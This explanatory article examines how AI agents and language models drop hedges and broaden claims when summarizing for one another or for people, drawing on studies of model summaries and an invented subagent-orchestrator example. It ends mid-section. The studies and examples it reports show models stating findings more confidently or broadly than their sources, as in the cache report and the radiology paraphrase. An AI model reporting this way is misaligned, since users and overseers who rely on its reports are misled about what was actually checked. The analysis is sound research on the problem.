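# How hedges disappear and confidence grows when AI agents summarize findings for one another

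## What is a hedge, and how is it lost between one agent and the next?

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may", "suggests" or "not confirmed". Hedges are one kind of qualification, which is anything that limits a claim, such as a sample size, a condition, the name of a source, or a note that nobody checked part of the claim. People drop qualifications when they retell things, and language models do too when they summarize or rewrite a text. When the new text expresses more certainty than its source, this is called certainty inflation.

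Some AI systems create more chances for a hedge to be lost because they split a task among several language models, which pass their findings to each other as short written summaries. A tentative result can be rewritten two or more times before a person sees it. The best measurements of certainty inflation come from a simpler setting, in which one model rewrites or summarizes one text. Direct tests of cooperating agents are few and recent, and a rate measured in one setting can't be assumed to hold in the other.

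### Why reports are short

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an AI agent as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model runs a search or opens a file, takes in the result, and goes on to the next step. Everything it has available while it works, from its instructions to the files it has opened, sits in its context window. Developers measure the window's fixed size in tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter on average than an English word.

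In many systems, one model instance, the orchestrator, divides a task among subagents and combines their results. Each subagent is a separate model instance with its own context window. When it finishes, it returns a text report, which is usually all the orchestrator receives of its work. Passing a report or any other result from one agent to the next is called a handoff.

*Explore the context window*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, describes a simulated session in which a user wants to change how a program handles session timeouts. The orchestrator starts a subagent to do the research. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of source files and returns 420 tokens, perhaps 300 words, which is about one token for every fifteen it read. The ratio is steeper on larger jobs. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often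 returns between 1,000 and 2,000.

Subagents' summaries are short by design. Anthropic recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that nobody will need again. The concern is context rot, in which a model gets worse at recalling what its context window contains as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic attributes this partly to the architecture of language models, which relates every token to every other, so that *n* tokens make *n*² pairs and the model becomes less able to keep track of them all in a long context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for its coding tool Codex, gives much the same reason and advises that subagents return summaries instead of raw intermediate output.

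Some practitioners consider keeping material out of the orchestrator's context the whole point of a subagent. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, ranks it above any gain in speed. He describes a coding session in which his orchestrator, while checking on a running subagent, twice loaded the subagent's entire transcript, which ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Both transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context on every later turn. Garg calls his view a belief, not a measurement, and his essay grew out of one incident, but both companies document the design he defends.

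The subagent does not pass on its notes, failed attempts and raw numbers, so the next agent lacks the context that would have made a doubt visible. A word like "may" is lost while a model is writing, not while software is delivering the report. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates system messages and can add a backslash or a warning line, but according to Anthropic the scan never removes or rewords anything.

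That happens at least twice, when the subagent turns its work into a report and when the orchestrator turns that report into an answer. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers building their own agents, warns that the orchestrator may summarize a subagent's report again, and that developers who want the user to see the original wording must include an instruction to preserve it. Claude Code also lets subagents start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, so a finding from the bottom layer passes through three reports and the orchestrator's answer before the user reads it.

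An agent can also hand work to itself. In compaction, a model summarizes a conversation that is close to the limit of its context window, and the agent continues from the summary. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, important code, errors and their fixes, and pending tasks, but drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Anthropic cautions that overly aggressive compaction can lose subtle details whose importance only becomes clear later. A remark that a test never ran could easily be one of those details.

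### Five kinds of qualification

A model can drop a qualification in several ways, and some are much harder to spot than a deleted "may". The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of qualification | With it | Without it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hedge | "The slowdown may come from the database." | "The slowdown comes from the database." |
| Sample or scope limit | "In the 12 log files I opened, all from one server, the error follows a restart." | "The error follows a restart." |
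| Attribution to a source | "According to the vendor, the patch closes the security hole." | "The patch closes the security hole." |
| Stated probability | "There is a 40% chance that the migration finishes by Friday." | "The migration could finish by Friday." |
| Note of what was not checked | "All unit tests pass. The integration tests did not run." | "All unit tests pass." |

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models rewrite scientific and medical sentences, gives a real example of a lost hedge. A radiology report described increased empty space behind the breastbone as possibly explained by chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), among other diagnoses. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, attributed the space to COPD in its paraphrase, dropping both "possibly" and the mention of other diagnoses. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating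 COPD too early. In this example one model rewrote one passage, with no agents involved.

Attribution tells the reader whose word a claim rests on. In Garg's essay, for example, his orchestrator reported that its status checks had used more tokens than all the duplicated work of four subagents. Garg adds that the orchestrator was judging its own mistake and that he had no token counts for individual calls, so the ranking is the orchestrator's account and not a measured fact. Without that caveat, the ranking would read as an established finding about the efficiency of multi-agent systems.

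A summary can make a stated probability less precise while seeming faithful, for example by turning "a 40% chance" into "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express uncertainty, cites experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. An orchestrator that receives only the word can't recover the original number.

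Notes about what was not checked are the easiest to lose. Such a note is usually a sentence of its own, so a writer can delete it and every remaining sentence will still be true, whereas removing a hedge requires changing the sentence it limits. Software can supply a few notes about missing checks. For example, Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit. But if a subagent finishes normally without running an important test, the note exists only if the subagent writes it.

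### Certainty, truth and calibration

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim. Belem and colleagues treat it as a quantity $c$ between 0 and 1, and for an original text $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$ they define the change as

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o).$$

A positive $\delta$ indicates certainty inflation, and a negative $\delta$ means the rewrite is more cautious than the original. The formula compares the two texts and does not measure whether the claim is true.

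A claim can be true and still overstate the evidence. If a subagent has weak evidence that a database is causing a slowdown but reports the cause as fact, it has overstated the evidence even if the database later turns out to be the culprit. If it had instead written "the database may be the cause; I found one slow query", that would have been a fair account of the evidence even if the cause lay elsewhere. Checking a summary for factual errors therefore won't reliably catch inflated certainty, because the summary may not contain any.

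Calibration is different again. It is the match between stated confidence and how often claims turn out correct. Ulmer and colleagues give the standard definition: if a model attaches confidence $\hat{p}$ to its prediction $\hat{y}$ and the correct answer is $y$, the model is calibrated when

$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p}) = \hat{p}.$$

If an agent is well calibrated, about 45 in 100 of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.45 should be right. Calibration is a property of many predictions, so a reader can't judge it from one sentence in a report.

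Faithfulness to a source can conflict with calibration. If an overcautious subagent writes "probably" in front of findings that turn out correct 95 times in 100, an orchestrator that deletes every "probably" will bring the stated confidence closer to the real success rate. But it still distorts the reports, because nothing in them justified the deletion, and it would make the same cut in the reports of a subagent that was right only half the time.

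### An invented example: the cache library

A team runs a web service and asks an orchestrator whether to adopt a new cache library, a piece of software that keeps recent results in memory so that the service need not compute them again. The orchestrator tells a subagent to measure what the library does to latency, the time a user waits for a response. The team, the library and all the numbers are invented. The subagent's working notes read:

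> In five benchmark runs on one machine, latency changed by −21%, −18%, −16%, −14%, and +9% with the library, an average reduction of 12%. The library probably reduces latency at light traffic. The cause of the slow run is unknown, and heavy load was not tested.

Its report to the orchestrator reads: "The library reduces latency by 12%."

The number is correct and would pass a check against the notes, but the report drops nearly everything that limited it. It omits the word "probably", the five runs, the single machine, the light traffic, the run that came out slower, and the note about heavy load. It also leaves out that the figure comes from the subagent's own benchmark, so the orchestrator cannot tell it from a number in the library's advertising.

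"Average 12% lower" described five completed runs, while "reduces latency by 12%" describes how the library performs on any machine and at any level of traffic. This is overgeneralization, in which a summary applies a finding to more situations than its source did. The number 12 also makes the claim sound precise because, as Ulmer and colleagues point out, people tend to read round numbers as approximate and other numbers as precise. The five runs do not support much precision. If one treats them as independent and their variation as roughly bell-shaped, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from a slowdown of about 3% to a gain of about 27%.

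The orchestrator then answers the team: "Adopt the library."

This step drops the size of the gain, which was the last sign that anyone had measured it. It also turns a finding into a recommendation that covers the whole life of the service, including its busiest hours, the one condition that the notes single out as untested. The orchestrator never received the warning about heavy load. Given a one-line report of a 12% improvement, adopting the library is a fairly natural conclusion, and a reviewer who read only the report and the answer would see only a small inference between them.

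The orchestrator can still be criticized for not asking for more detail. A percentage reported without the number of runs, the machine or the traffic level is weak support for changing a live service. In Claude Code, for example, an orchestrator can usually resume a finished subagent with its full history, although the built-in Explore and Plan types run once and cannot be resumed. But a short, confident sentence gives an orchestrator little reason to go back and ask.

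### When leaving out a qualification is a fault

A summary that kept every reservation in the notes would defeat its purpose. Ulmer and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be only as precise as the situation requires. A workable test for a report between agents is whether restoring a missing qualification would make the reader decide differently, or want to check something before deciding. If it would, the omission was a fault. Leaving out the heavy-load note is enough to make the cache report fail this test. The report could have left out the five individual percentages if it had mentioned that one run in five was slower.

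Some hedges can be removed without any loss to the reader. Boilerplate such as "Results may vary between environments" fits every benchmark, so it tells the reader nothing about a particular one. People also hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt. They soften criticism out of politeness, as in "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" (an example from Ulmer and colleagues), and they do so more with a manager or a teacher than with an equal. Academic authors hedge partly because their discipline expects it, as Belem and colleagues note.

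A reader of "the library may reduce latency" cannot tell whether the "may" is a habit or reflects a test run that came out slower. A model that has learned to cut filler can also delete hedges that carry information. Researchers who compare expressed certainty count both kinds of deletion as inflation, so the rates they measure probably include some harmless edits.

A report can also drop a hedge when later evidence resolves the doubt. If the subagent writes "heavy load not tested", then runs the benchmark under heavy load and finds a similar gain in every run, the report can leave out the earlier note. The new evidence has to address the same doubt, though. Ten more runs at light traffic would make the average more reliable but wouldn't show how the library performs under heavy load. A second subagent's report that the library is fast doesn't resolve the doubt either if that report has also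 lost its conditions.

Some limits are real but do not matter to the decision. If the service is an internal tool with ten users, the missing heavy-load test is irrelevant, and dwelling on it would waste the team's time. Judging this takes knowledge of the decision, which the subagent often lacks. A Claude Code subagent does not see the conversation between the user and the orchestrator, unless it is a fork, which starts with a copy of that conversation. Anthropic explains that the only content other subagents receive from the conversation is the task prompt the orchestrator writes. If the prompt reads "measure the library's effect on latency" and leaves out the number of users, the subagent cannot work out which limits the team could safely ignore.

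The two steps therefore call for different standards. An orchestrator can safely drop a limit that it receives and finds irrelevant. But if the subagent leaves the limit out, the orchestrator has to resume the subagent or open its transcript to recover it, and Garg's session shows how opening transcripts can harm the orchestrator's context. In doubtful cases, a subagent does less harm by keeping a specific limit, such as an untested condition or a contrary result, than by omitting it. Generic caution, however, would make every report longer without informing the orchestrator.

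## How often do language models strengthen claims when they summarize or rewrite a text?

Language models often strengthen claims, but the measured rate ranges from almost none to nearly three summaries in four, depending on the model, the task and what counts as strengthening. Most of the numbers come from two studies. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often summaries overgeneralize. Belem and colleagues measured how sure a rewritten text sounds. In both studies one model worked on one text, with no orchestrator or subagent.

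### Broader claims in 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee ran the first large test of this kind, on ten models from 2023 to early 2025. They collected 200 abstracts, half from four general medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from four multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*, and added 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. They varied the prompt and settings and repeated some tests, which produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

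Coders then looked in every source and every summary for three markers of a broad claim:

- A generic claim describes a whole category with no quantity attached, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense claim turns something observed in one sample into a standing fact. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
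- An action-guiding claim tells people what to do. The abstract of one study described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for patients with heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

Strengthening a claim can remove several details at once. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body-mass index.

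A text counted as generalized if its conclusions contained at least one marker, and as restricted otherwise. Two experts coded all the texts. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, applied the same criteria to 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 (Cohen-style kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries had one when the model was given a plain request. The odds ratios are the exponentials of the published coefficients from a regression over all the abstracts that a model summarized.

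| Model | Generalized summaries, of 100 | Change from the 20 originals | Odds ratio against originals |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | +69 | 39.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | +45 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | +31 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | +30 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | +26 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | +21 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | +20 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | +14 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | +11 | 1.3 |
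| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 | 0.9 |

An odds ratio compares odds, and readers easily mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. An event with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so if summaries are generalized with probability $p_s$ and originals with probability $p_o$,

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_s/(1-p_s)}{p_o/(1-p_o)}.$$

The share of generalized conclusions rose from 20 in 100 in the originals to 89 in 100 in LLaMA 3.3's summaries, a factor of between four and five. The odds rose much more, from 0.25 (20/80) to about 8.1 (89/11), a raw ratio of about 32. The regression estimate of that ratio is 39. For all models pooled, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts.

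The three Claude models had the lowest rates as a group, and none differed significantly from the originals. But I would not read much into which models crossed the significance threshold.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 have nearly identical results, yet Peters and Chin-Yee list ChatGPT-4.5, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the six models that broadened claims significantly. Neither model's p-value (0.047 and 0.064) meets the 0.025 threshold they set for that regression. The gap between Claude 2 and LLaMA 3.3 is much too large to depend on the choice of threshold.

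Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same developer. LLaMA's count of generalized summaries rose from 51 in version 2 to 89 in version 3.3, and Claude's rose from 19 to 31 to 40 over successive versions. But OpenAI's ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o.

The older models did nearly all of their broadening when summarizing the medical abstracts. Of all 200 original abstracts, 108 had a generalized conclusion, and subtracting the medical ones leaves 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. The same subtraction gives 91 for GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of those 100 abstracts, 88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 83 for LLaMA 2's. A yes-or-no measure can hardly register further broadening when 88 of 100 texts already count as broad. The high rates therefore apply to carefully restricted text, such as a subagent's careful report.

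Models seldom narrowed conclusions. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 medical abstracts that had restricted conclusions and narrowed 2 of the 20 that had generalized ones. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 and narrowed 3 of the 20. Only Claude 2 narrowed more abstracts than it broadened, with 13 narrowed and 10 broadened out of all 200.

In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the 200 abstracts, a quantified claim became generic 51 times, past tense became present 41 times, and a description became a recommendation only 5 times. The model also dropped 7 recommendations that were in the originals. The other three older models likewise dropped more recommendations than they added. Turning a finding into "Adopt the library", as in the cache example, is thus the rarest of the three kinds of broadening in these data, at least when the prompt asks only for a summary. An orchestrator usually has to answer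 a question or make a decision, which this experiment did not test.

### The comparison with expert summaries

People also overstate research when they retell it, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert summaries of the same 100 clinical articles. The expert summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short summaries of medical articles, written by specialists for other specialists.

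The models' summaries differed significantly from both the articles (odds ratio 6.72) and the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles (odds ratio about 1.3). The odds ratio against the experts varied widely by model, at about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

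If experts wrote a generalized conclusion in 30% of their summaries, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that the models did so in about 68%, a little more than twice as often. The comparison is also narrow, because it included no Claude or LLaMA model and the experts wrote for readers who care about the limits of a trial. Press officers, who have reasons to promote a result, might have done no better than the models.

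News coverage of this study left out some of those limits. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. The comparison with experts covered 600 summaries and no Llama model, and the figure of five is an odds ratio.

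### Measuring a change in certainty

Coders can agree fairly easily on whether a verb is in the past tense, but less easily on how sure a sentence sounds. Belem and colleagues first tried tools that score the certainty of each text separately, but these missed obvious changes. One classifier, trained on human ratings, gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The first score was already so close to the maximum that a stronger verb could barely raise it.

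They therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the source and the rewrite directly. The model saw them labelled only as Text A and Text B, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers picked the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the weaker one. If they picked different texts, the pair counted as a tie. Such conflicts occurred in roughly 7% to 18% of the pairs from the scientific tasks.

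The resulting measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ whose certainty differs from that of the source:

$$\mathrm{CD}(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_o, x_M) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{1}_{[\delta(x_o, x_M) \neq 0]}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the change in certainty $\delta$ is not zero and 0 otherwise, so its average over all pairs is the share of pairs whose certainty changed. The measure counts both certainty inflation and deflation.

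To check the judge against people, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 annotators and excluded 9 who failed quality checks. Each of the remaining 129 compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. The annotators agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Two careful readers will therefore often disagree about whether the certainty changed at all in a given pair.

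The annotators agreed only weakly with one another, but their average rating is still useful because individual quirks tend to cancel out. Ratings from the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had a rank correlation of 0.47 with that average, while a typical annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of all the others. The judge is thus at least as good a guide to the general reader's impression as one randomly chosen person, which is a modest standard. The annotators compared scientific findings, so this check doesn't directly cover the radiology sentences that the study also used.

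In tests on artificial pairs, an early version of the judge, which chose between Text A, Text B and a tie, recognized 99 of 100 sentences that had become less certain and 91 of 100 that had become more certain. On 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it found a consistent difference in 13, with 9 toward more certainty and 4 toward less. Three of the researchers agreed poorly on such pairs (kappa 0.22), so some of the 13 may be real differences. The final prompt has worked examples and a finer scale and may do better, but a distortion rate of 12% or 13% could still consist largely of differences that few readers would notice.

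### How often certainty changes in a single rewrite

The main experiment used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased each finding and also rewrote it as a journalist at *The New York Times* might. They paraphrased each radiology sentence and also simplified it for a patient. The table shows the percentage of outputs whose certainty changed in either direction.

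| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The paraphrasing figures are more surprising, since paraphrasing doesn't call for a more dramatic claim. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed a statement that the happiness from having a child "may be" strongest at the first birth to say that it "is". When rewriting in news style, Claude and Gemini often opened with a phrase such as "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano tended to keep the original "We find".

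Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In the scientific tasks, the ratio of increases to decreases was between 1.5 and 2.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and Qwen3, 1.0 for Llama 3.3, and 0.9 for GPT-5.4 nano. In the radiology tasks, it was between 1.5 and 3.0 for four of the models and 0.6 for Llama 3.3.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models raise certainty more often than they lower it simply because a hedged sentence has more room to become certain than to become doubtful. They ranked the sources by certainty and compared the lowest quarter with the highest. In the scientific tasks, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain texts and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. The difference in room can't explain that imbalance, because the two groups were the same size. Claude and Gemini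 even strengthened about 20% of the findings in the most certain group.

The rates depend heavily on how large a change must be to count. When only the answers "Clearly A" and "Clearly B" counted, distortion rates in news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still strengthened claims 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they weakened them. A second evaluator, a smaller classifier that scores each text separately, also gave lower figures. In radiology paraphrasing, it found changes in 6–13% of the five models' outputs, compared with 24–38% for the main judge. The classifier is poor at detecting increases, so its figures are probably too low. The tendency to strengthen claims held up better under both checks than any particular percentage did.

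### Larger models

For cost reasons, Belem and colleagues tested larger models on only two of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of each model's outputs that made a claim more certain or less certain. For each task, the two figures add up to the model's distortion rate.

| Model | News style, more certain | News style, less certain | Radiology paraphrase, more certain | Radiology paraphrase, less certain |
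| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Claude's distortion rate in news writing fell with model size, from 74.8% for Haiku to 55.7% for Opus 4.7, but barely changed in radiology. GPT-5.4 did no better overall than GPT-5.4 nano in news writing, but it weakened 31.0% of the findings and strengthened only 15.1%. In radiology, it strengthened sentences almost six times as often as it weakened them. The direction of the error seems to depend on both the model and the task, so it would be a mistake to describe any of these models as simply overconfident or cautious.

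The judge is a GPT model, so it might be biased towards other GPT models. But the separate classifier also gave the small GPT models lower rates than the other small models in news writing, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Human-written news

Science journalism often drops hedges, and a model asked to write like a journalist may be imitating this. Belem and colleagues ran their judge on news sentences that people had written about the same 397 findings. It detected a change of certainty in 23.9% of those sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the five models' rewrites.

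They warn against treating this as a controlled comparison between people and models. The journalists had not received the same instructions, and may have known more about the research than the one sentence a model was given. A writer who had interviewed the scientists could have had good reason to state a finding more or less firmly. The result makes it unlikely that models merely reproduce the average habits of science reporters, but it doesn't show how people would do if they had to rewrite the same isolated sentences. The comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch* has a similar weakness, since the experts there also worked to their own brief.

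### Whole abstracts and reports

Subagents summarize more than one sentence at a time, so the results on whole documents are more relevant here. Belem and colleagues had the five models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts and summarize each in a single sentence. The models also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The judge matched each claim in the source with its counterpart in the output and compared their certainty. The calculation excluded claims without a counterpart.

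In the abstracts, 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims changed in certainty. This rate was lower than in the single-sentence tasks, but the changes were much more lopsided, with inflation 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as deflation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest ratio and strengthened 21.0% of the matched claims. At that rate, a rewrite that kept five claims from an abstract would contain about one strengthened claim on average. In the radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of matched sentences changed, and inflation was 0.9 to 4.6 times as common as deflation.

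Nobody has compared these document-level judgments with human ones. The researchers checked the radiology version on 160 artificial pairs, but they used the same pairs to refine the prompt, and they had no such set for the abstracts. They call the results initial evidence. In some domains, certainty can increase further when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output.

### Scope and certainty can move in opposite directions

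Both studies compare a model's text with its source and count a small change the same as a large one. But they measure different things, so a single sentence can score differently on each.

One abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, aspirin had led to more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations. This summary broadens the claim by dropping the 90 days and the osteoarthritis and moving into the present tense. It also adds "suggests", which a reader might well take as a sign of more doubt. Peters and Chin-Yee note that broadened claims often contained hedges of this kind, so an agent that checked reports only for missing hedges would not catch those claims.

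Llama 3.3 70B broadened the scope of claims far more than any other model in the 2025 study. In the later study, it distorted certainty more than any other model on average, but it didn't lean toward overstating certainty in the scientific tasks, and it leaned toward understating it in radiology. Its tendency to broaden claims evidently doesn't carry over to how certain it sounds.

The studies disagree even more about how Claude ranks. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing science because it kept closest to the scope of its sources. Belem and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed certainty in three-quarters of its news rewrites, and that Opus 4.7 strengthened claims in news rewrites about twice as often as GPT-5.4. The two studies tested different versions of Claude, and the share of summaries that overgeneralized had already risen from Claude 2 to Claude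 3.7. The news prompt also encourages a journalist's tone, whereas the 2025 prompts were for summaries. The prompt can't fully explain the difference, because Haiku 4.5 also had the most lopsided results on academic abstracts, where the prompt specified an academic tone. No one has applied both studies' measures to the same outputs, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from the measures. For now, the 2025 recommendation is a weak reason to choose a current Claude model for preserving hedges.

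### Clinical notes and the search for replications

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) comes closest to an independent replication. It is a benchmark of 1,200 clinical documents, with 9,184 annotations that place statements on a five-level scale of certainty. Three models summarized or revised the documents. With a basic prompt, each model kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. About two in five of the statements that remained were written as definite claims.

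That rate is far above the 2% to 5% that Belem and colleagues found in whole radiology reports, probably mostly because the two studies counted different things. Belem and colleagues counted every matched sentence, and most sentences in a findings section describe what the image shows, whereas the clinical benchmark counted statements annotated for diagnostic uncertainty. The benchmark's rate is more relevant to a clinician or an orchestrator, because a low average over a whole report can hide a high rate of lost hedges in the few sentences that express doubt.

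The benchmark is also relevant to using models as judges. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked statements by certainty, it got the exact order right 86% of the time for two statements but only 48% of the time for five, and it had particular trouble separating "probable" from "possible". GPT-5.4 mini is a different model and compares only two texts at a time, which is easier, but rewrites often differ from their sources by about as much as "probable" differs from "possible".

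The strength of a summary's claims also depends on the text the model starts from. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on a few journals from a single publisher. The model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, though only in some fields. Both large studies used abstracts as the standard of faithfulness for much of their data, so a summary that matched its abstract perfectly could still overstate the paper. A research subagent that can open only the abstract may overstate the paper in the same way.

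A short search in October 2026 found no direct replication of either large study and no comparable test on a model released since the middle of 2026. Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May of that year. The newest models could have higher or lower rates, and the results so far give little basis for a guess. Newer models broadened claims more in the 2025 study, while larger models distorted certainty less than smaller ones in some model families and about as much in others.

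### Must a summary generalize?

One objection is that much of what these studies count as error is ordinary, useful writing, because a summary has to leave things out and readers usually want to know what a result means beyond the sample. Peters and Chin-Yee accept much of this. They agree that science depends on generalizing from samples and that generic claims can make findings easier to understand, and they did not assess whether any particular generalization was justified. Their narrower standard was that if a user asks only for a summary of a text, the summary should not claim more than the text does.

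The objection is strongest where a change of tense is counted as broadening. Leading medical journals often prefer the past tense, so some abstracts may say "was associated" because of house style, and a reader may see no difference when a model writes "is associated". Some of the measured broadening in medical abstracts could therefore be a change of style. The objection is much weaker for the dulaglutide summary, which left out the dose and duration and added a claim of safety.

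The expert summaries are the best evidence that brevity does not require broader claims. *NEJM Journal Watch* authors condensed whole articles without a significant increase in generalized conclusions. The faithful wording is often no longer than the broader one, as with "reduced" instead of "reduces". Peters told Live Science that generalization "can seem benign, or even helpful", until it turns out to have changed the meaning.

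Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether the reader can recover the missing context, and that AI tools for reading the literature should report both. By that standard, the same omission can be minor for a person who can click through to the abstract and find the sample and dose in a few seconds, but serious for an orchestrator that receives only "the drug is effective" and has no sign that a sample or a dose is missing.

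## Which qualifications are missing from the reports agents pass to each other?

An orchestrator that reads "the drug is effective" can't tell why the report gives no sample size or dose. The subagent may never have written them down, even in its notes. It may have noted them and then cut them to keep the report short, or it may have filled in a template that had no place for them. The fix depends on the cause, since a higher word limit can restore details that the subagent cut for space but not details it never recorded.

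The kinds of evidence also differ. Researchers have tested length limits on handoffs between agents, though in invented scenarios. The evidence on doubts that models don't write down comes from models that answered questions or carried out a research project alone, and the evidence on templates comes mostly from compaction.

### Doubts that nobody wrote down

A subagent can pass on a doubt only by putting it into words, and the words help only if they mean roughly the same thing each time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. The prompt told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence $s$, Liu and Cohan drew $K$ further answers $R_1, \ldots, R_K$ to the same question and had another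 model check which of them contradicted it:

$$\mathrm{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[R_k \text{ contradicts } s].$$

If 2 of 10 further answers contradict the sentence, the confidence is 0.8. They then averaged this number over the set $S_E$ of all sentences in which the model used a given hedge $E$:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s \in S_E}\mathrm{conf}(s).$$

This average, called the marker internal confidence, is the level of confidence that "perhaps" or "probably" stands for when that model writes it. The test is lenient because each model may use a hedge in its own way. A model could write "perhaps" whenever its confidence was near 0.9 and still pass, as long as it did so consistently.

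The models were fairly steady within a single dataset, where the confidence in an individual sentence differed from the average for its hedge by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. The difference grew to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the average came from a different dataset. The averages for different hedges were also close together. For GPT-5, their standard deviation within a dataset was about 16% of their mean, or about 0.13 if the mean were 0.8. GPT-5's error from one dataset to another was 0.26, twice that. An orchestrator that receives "probably" for one finding and "possibly" for another can hardly use the wording to decide which to check first.

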